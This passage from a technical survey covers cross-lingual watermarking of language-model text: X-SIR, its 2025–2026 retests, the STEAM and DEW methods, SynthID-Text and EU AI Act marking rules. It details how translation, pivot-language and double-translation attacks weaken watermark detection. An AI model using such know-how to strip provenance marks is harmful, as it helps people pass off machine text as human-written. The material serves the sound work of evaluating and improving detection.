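Word pieces are a problem in supported languages too. If a tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", no dictionary entry links the pieces to the French "incroyable", and each piece is likely to remain in its own cluster. Inflected forms can also be missing from the dictionary. One that lists only the German base form "kalt" (cold) has no entry for "kaltes", as in "kaltes Wasser" (cold water). "Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?" (Mohamed and Gubri, 2025) traces failures in languages with less online text to a shortage of full-word tokens.

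The first version of the paper also listed word order as a limit, but the published version leaves this out. In "I have read the book", the model chooses "read" after "I have". In the German "Ich habe das Buch gelesen", it chooses the matching word, "gelesen", after "Ich habe das Buch". The two contexts differ in meaning, so the same cluster can be green in one and red in the other. The published method does not correct for this.

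He and colleagues write that X-SIR "does not solve the issue of cross-lingual consistency". Their code supports the four models in the table and the five languages in the dictionary, and includes instructions for adding others. The *MarkLLM* toolkit made X-SIR easy to run alongside other watermarks, but its original tests did not include CWRA. According to the toolkit's update log, Zihan Tang contributed a re-translation attack in July 2024.

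## 2025 and 2026: retests of X-SIR, newer defences and watermarks in use

He et al. built X-SIR for five languages, all with plenty of text online. In 2025 and 2026, other groups tested it on newer models and in about twenty more languages. X-SIR usually detected the watermark in translated text better than chance, but seldom well enough at the low false positive rates needed to support an accusation.

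### Into English and out of it

Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025) compared X-SIR with KGW and two other watermarks in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian. They first titled the study *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* and published it that November as *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations*. X-SIR's watermark weakened when the final text was in a different language from the one the model had written in. Translating the text back into the original language preserved more of the watermark, because the words matched the original clusters again.

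X-SIR also detected watermarks better in translations into English than in translations out of English. Al Ghanim and colleagues found that its clusters contain more English words than words from other languages. An English word in a translation is therefore more likely to share a cluster with the word it replaced.

Later results in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?* fit this pattern. Mohamed and Gubri extended X-SIR's dictionary to 17 languages besides English and tested it on three open models. These are the mean AUCs over the 17 languages:

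| Model | English text translated into the other language | CWRA, with the other language as pivot and English as the final language |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-23 8B | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| LLaMAX-3 8B | 0.76 | 0.79 |

X-SIR works better against CWRA when the user wants the final text in English. Even then, it caught only 20% to 37% of the texts on average, depending on the model, at a 1% false positive rate. In *CLSA*, Ganesan (2025) reported an AUC of 0.823 for X-SIR under CWRA with Chinese as the pivot language. Under heavier rewriting, the AUC was 0.53, close to chance.

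Al Ghanim and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare watermarked and unwatermarked texts. It rated X-SIR's text as good as or better than the unwatermarked text in 26% to 35% of cases, depending on the language, and KGW's in 47% to 57%.

This comparison puts X-SIR at a disadvantage because it uses a strength δ of 2 for both watermarks, twice the value that He and colleagues used for X-SIR. Both watermarks raise the logits of green tokens, but X-SIR also lowers those of red tokens by about δ, so the gap between green and red was about 4 for X-SIR and 2 for KGW. A gap of 4 multiplies the odds of a green token by e⁴, about 55, compared with 7.4 for KGW. A bias that strong is likely to harm the text whether or not tokens are grouped into clusters.

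### Seventeen languages

For their main test, Mohamed and Gubri had the models write English texts and translated them with Google Translate. They sorted the 17 languages into high-, medium- and low-resource groups by how well the bilingual dictionaries cover them. The low-resource group consists of Bengali, Persian, Vietnamese, Hebrew, Ukrainian and Tamil. These are the averages on Aya-23 8B:

| Language group | AUC, KGW | AUC, X-SIR | TPR at 1% false positives, KGW | TPR at 1%, X-SIR |
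|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (5) | 0.732 | 0.786 | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Medium-resource (6) | 0.694 | 0.721 | 18.7% | 12.6% |
| Low-resource (6) | 0.673 | 0.689 | 15.2% | 10.9% |

X-SIR had a slightly higher AUC than KGW in every group, but a lower one in Korean, Bengali and Tamil. Tamil was its worst language, at 0.560 compared with 0.575 for KGW. At a 1% false positive rate, KGW detected more texts than X-SIR in all 17 languages. X-SIR was therefore the worse choice on this model when a strict threshold is needed, even though He and colleagues designed it to withstand translation.

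Mohamed and Gubri blame the lower AUCs in some languages on a shortage of full-word tokens. A tokenizer gives a word its own token only if the word is frequent in the training data. It therefore splits most words of less common languages into pieces, which a dictionary can't link. Only 0.13% of the dictionary's Hebrew words are single tokens. On all three models, languages with more full-word tokens tended to have higher AUCs. If this explanation is right, a larger dictionary would help little, because most of the added words would not be single tokens.

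Another of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the explanation. They left one of the original five languages out of the dictionary and tested translations into that language. If the clusters carried most of the watermark, leaving out French should make French translations much harder to detect. But across 16 language combinations, including the language raised the average AUC by only 0.01 on Aya-23 and lowered it by 0.03 on Llama-3.2. (The main text describes these changes as the effect of removing a language, but the tables define them as the effect of adding it.)

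The clusters did help in some cases. On Aya-23, including German in the clusters raised the AUC for English-to-German translations from 0.736 to 0.802. This gain of 0.066 is far smaller than the gain of 0.29 over SIR that He and colleagues reported for Chinese on Baichuan-7B.

KGW's AUC also fell from the high-resource group to the low-resource one, by 0.06 compared with 0.10 for X-SIR. KGW has no clusters, so missing clusters can't explain its decline. All five high-resource languages use the Latin alphabet, so names and other words that pass through translation unchanged may explain some of it.

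### STEAM: translating the text back before detection

Al Ghanim and colleagues suggested translating suspect texts into English before running X-SIR's detector. Mohamed and Gubri developed a more general method of this kind, STEAM (Search-based Translation-Enhanced Approach for Multilingual watermarking). The model writes with an ordinary watermark such as KGW, and only detection changes:

1. A translator turns the suspect text into a candidate language.
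2. The detector computes the watermark strength of the result, using a baseline for that language.
3. A search program uses the scores so far to choose the next candidate from a pool of 133 languages.
4. After 20 languages, the detector keeps the highest score.

If someone translates a watermarked English text into Bengali and STEAM translates it back into English, many of the original phrases return, and their tokens are again green more often than chance. Re-translation is a weaker attack than CWRA for the same reason.

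The search avoids trying all 133 languages. The program scores three randomly chosen languages, then fits a statistical model that predicts the other languages' scores from features of their grammar and sounds. It next tries the language that seems most likely to beat the highest score so far, and updates the model after each result.

The baseline corrects for differences between languages that have nothing to do with the watermark. Llama 3's tokenizer splits Tamil characters into fragments, and one fragment makes up 21.5% of all tokens in the Tamil texts. If that fragment happens to be green, every Tamil text gets a high score. STEAM therefore replaces γ, the expected share of green tokens, with γ_ℓ, the share that 500 human-written texts in language ℓ actually contain:

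z_ℓ = (g − γ_ℓn) / √(nγ_ℓ(1 − γ_ℓ))

Plain KGW has no mechanism for surviving translation, yet after translation into Tamil its AUC was 0.877 on Llama-3.2, compared with 0.575 on Aya-23. Frequent fragments may also explain this result.

On Aya-23, STEAM's AUC was between 0.967 and 0.982 for all 17 languages, and low-resource languages did as well as the others. At a 1% false positive rate, STEAM still missed many watermarked texts. It detected between 46% (Korean) and 66% (Persian) of them, compared with 5% to 21% for X-SIR.

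Keeping the highest of 20 scores probably contributes to the misses, because it also raises the scores of unwatermarked texts and so requires a higher threshold. If each score of an unwatermarked text had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold and the scores were independent, the highest would have an 18% chance of exceeding it. To bring that down to 1%, the threshold on z would have to rise from about 2.3 to 3.3. The real effect is smaller because the 20 scores come from the same text and so aren't independent.

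STEAM also did worse on longer texts, although a longer text should give a detector more evidence. On Aya-23 with French, it detected the watermark in 88% of the shortest third of texts and 32% of the longest third. The same decline appeared in the other 16 languages, and Mohamed and Gubri don't explain it.

An attacker can make detection harder for STEAM by translating the text twice, for example from English into French and then into Korean. STEAM's average AUC fell to 0.884 under this attack, and it caught 28% of texts at a 1% false positive rate. Mohamed and Gubri point out that each extra translation also tends to lower the quality of the text. It made little difference whether STEAM used the same translator as the attacker. The AUC was at least 0.943 for all nine pairings of Google Translate, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-4o-mini.

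STEAM adds no cost when the model generates text. Checking one text takes up to 20 translations. The full set was free with Google Translate and cost $0.06 with DeepSeek, $0.18 with GPT-5 mini and $0.22 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A university that checked 10,000 essays with DeepSeek would pay about $600.

The paper is inconsistent about languages outside STEAM's pool. Its limitations section describes performance on them as "comparable to existing methods". But on Aya-23, STEAM's AUCs for ten such languages were 0.960 to 0.974, compared with 0.687 to 0.796 for X-SIR. On Llama-3.2, STEAM was also far ahead in nine of the ten languages, but its AUC for Arabic was only 0.670.

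It is also unclear which language Mohamed and Gubri removed from the pool. They write that they removed the language of the original watermarked text, which was English. Without English, STEAM could not recover the original tokens, so an AUC of 0.97 would be hard to explain. If they instead removed the language the attacker translated into, STEAM would lose little, because it could still translate the text back into English.

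All of STEAM's published tests start from English text. In CWRA the model writes in the pivot language, so STEAM would have to translate the final English text back into that language. The method allows for this, but the tests don't measure how well it works.

### One threshold for several languages

STEAM's baselines address a problem that also affects text nobody has translated. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, tested six watermarks on text that models wrote directly in eleven languages. They set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate in two ways, with one threshold for all eleven languages or with a separate one for each. For X-SIR, the average share of watermarked texts caught was:

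| Model | Base version, one threshold | Base version, threshold per language | Instruction-tuned, one threshold | Instruction-tuned, threshold per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 78.4% | 83.3% | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.6% | 82.9% | 8.1% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.5% | 79.4% | 4.3% | 28.6% |

On the base version of Qwen, X-SIR's AUC within each language averaged 0.978, so the watermark was present. But the shared threshold was too high for most languages, and X-SIR caught 82% of the Hindi texts but only 17% of the English ones. The problem remained when Nemecek and colleagues removed texts in which the model had drifted into another language, so they attribute it to the watermark rather than the model. The training meant to keep ordinary text's scores near 0 may work better in some languages than in others.

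A separate threshold for each language is practical because a detector can identify the language of a text. To set each threshold, the provider would need a collection of unwatermarked texts in that language.

The results for instruction-tuned models are more worrying because chatbots use these models to answer questions. A separate threshold helped much less with them. X-SIR caught at most 30% of their texts on average, even before any editing or translation. KGW caught 39% to 69% with a shared threshold, and SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's text watermark, caught 60% to 94%. The prompts also differed between the two versions, so instruction tuning may not be the only cause of the drop.

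### Replacing clusters with degrees of similarity

X-SIR either puts two tokens in the same cluster or treats them as unrelated. Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, replace the clusters with a continuous measure of similarity. Their method, Dual-Embedding Watermarking (DEW), needs no bilingual dictionary. It computes the bias of each candidate token in three steps:

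1. It looks up the token's embedding in the language model's own table, and a multilingual embedding model turns the preceding few tokens into a second vector.
2. It multiplies each vector by a secret random matrix. This gives both vectors the same number of dimensions, d, and hides the rule from anyone without the key.
3. It measures the cosine similarity s between the two results and adds λ · tanh(c√d · s) to the token's logit.

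Here λ sets the strength of the watermark and c controls how quickly the bias approaches its limits of −λ and +λ. The random matrices make s positive for some tokens and negative for others, with an average near 0. If "dog" and "Hund" have similar embeddings, they get similar biases in the same context. The detector adds up the biases of the tokens in the text.

Schäfer and colleagues compared DEW directly with X-SIR and other watermarks. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 200-token English texts and GPT-4o-mini translated them. The table gives the share of translations that each detector caught:

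| Watermark | German, 1% false positives | German, 5% | French, 1% | French, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 2.7% | 8.0% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| SynthID-Text | 2.3% | 6.1% | 2.5% | 6.9% |
| SIR | 21.1% | 50.5% | 18.0% | 46.9% |
| X-SIR | 29.3% | 56.8% | 21.3% | 48.4% |
| DEW, λ = 2 | 43.8% | 85.7% | 24.3% | 69.1% |
| DEW, λ = 2.5 | 52.1% | 90.4% | 29.9% | 75.4% |

DEW clearly outperforms X-SIR except for French at a 1% false positive rate, where the results varied enough between runs for the two to overlap. The false positive rates apply only to English, because Schäfer and colleagues set the thresholds on unwatermarked English text. The real rates for German and French could be higher or lower, as the audit by Nemecek and colleagues shows for other watermarks.

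X-SIR did better than DEW on paraphrased English, detecting 58.6% of texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 35.2% and 54.3% for DEW's two settings. DEW had less effect on text quality. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the model chose unwatermarked text over X-SIR's 20 percentage points more often than the reverse. The difference was 5 points for DEW with λ = 2 and 11 points with λ = 2.5.

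Schäfer and colleagues also switched off each half of DEW in turn, which tests the two conditions that He and colleagues had set out for surviving translation. With λ = 2, the full method caught 43.8% of German translations at a 1% false positive rate. It caught 4.3% when the bias depended on the meaning of the context but not of the token, and 0.5% when the bias depended on the meaning of the token but not of the context. DEW needed both conditions, as expected from He and colleagues' argument.

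DEW gives every token an embedding, even if the token is only part of a word, so it doesn't need full-word tokens as X-SIR does. Tests on German and French can't show whether the embedding of a Tamil fragment carries enough meaning to be useful.

### SynthID-Text and the EU's marking rules

SynthID-Text is in commercial use, unlike X-SIR, STEAM and DEW. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and uses secret functions to choose one. These functions depend on the exact tokens, which translation replaces. Google DeepMind acknowledged in May 2024 that the detector's confidence scores "can be greatly reduced" by thorough rewriting or translation. In tests by Schäfer and colleagues on Llama-3.2-3B, the detector caught 99.9% of untouched texts at a 1% false positive rate, but only 2.3% after translation into German, which is little better than guessing.

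Han, Li and colleagues (2025) studied re-translation, a milder test, in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*. They translated English texts from a small open model, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, into another language and back. The AUC was lowest with Chinese as the intermediate language and highest with Japanese, slightly ahead of Italian. Similarity to English can't explain why Japanese ranked highest. Han and colleagues conclude that translation quality matters, because a poor translation changes more of the wording. Their proposed fix, SynGuard, adds SIR's meaning-based bias to SynthID-Text.

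Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable format and make it detectable. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but the article sets no minimum detection rate after translation. Recital 133 mentions watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logging and fingerprints, which providers can use alone or together.

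Companies that build on another company's model also need to know whether its output is marked. In a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a developer found no metadata about origin in the Gemini API's responses. A representative first replied that the text had no watermark either, then corrected this and said it did. According to developers in the thread, European Commission guidelines let them rely on the model provider's marking, but require both marking and detection to be available.

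Google DeepMind's *SynthID* page lists text snippets among the things its detector can check. According to a later reply in the forum thread, however, the detector handles only images, video and audio, and Google offers no public tool for checking text from its hosted Gemini models. The reply adds that a text detector for Google's cloud customers is in development, with no release date.
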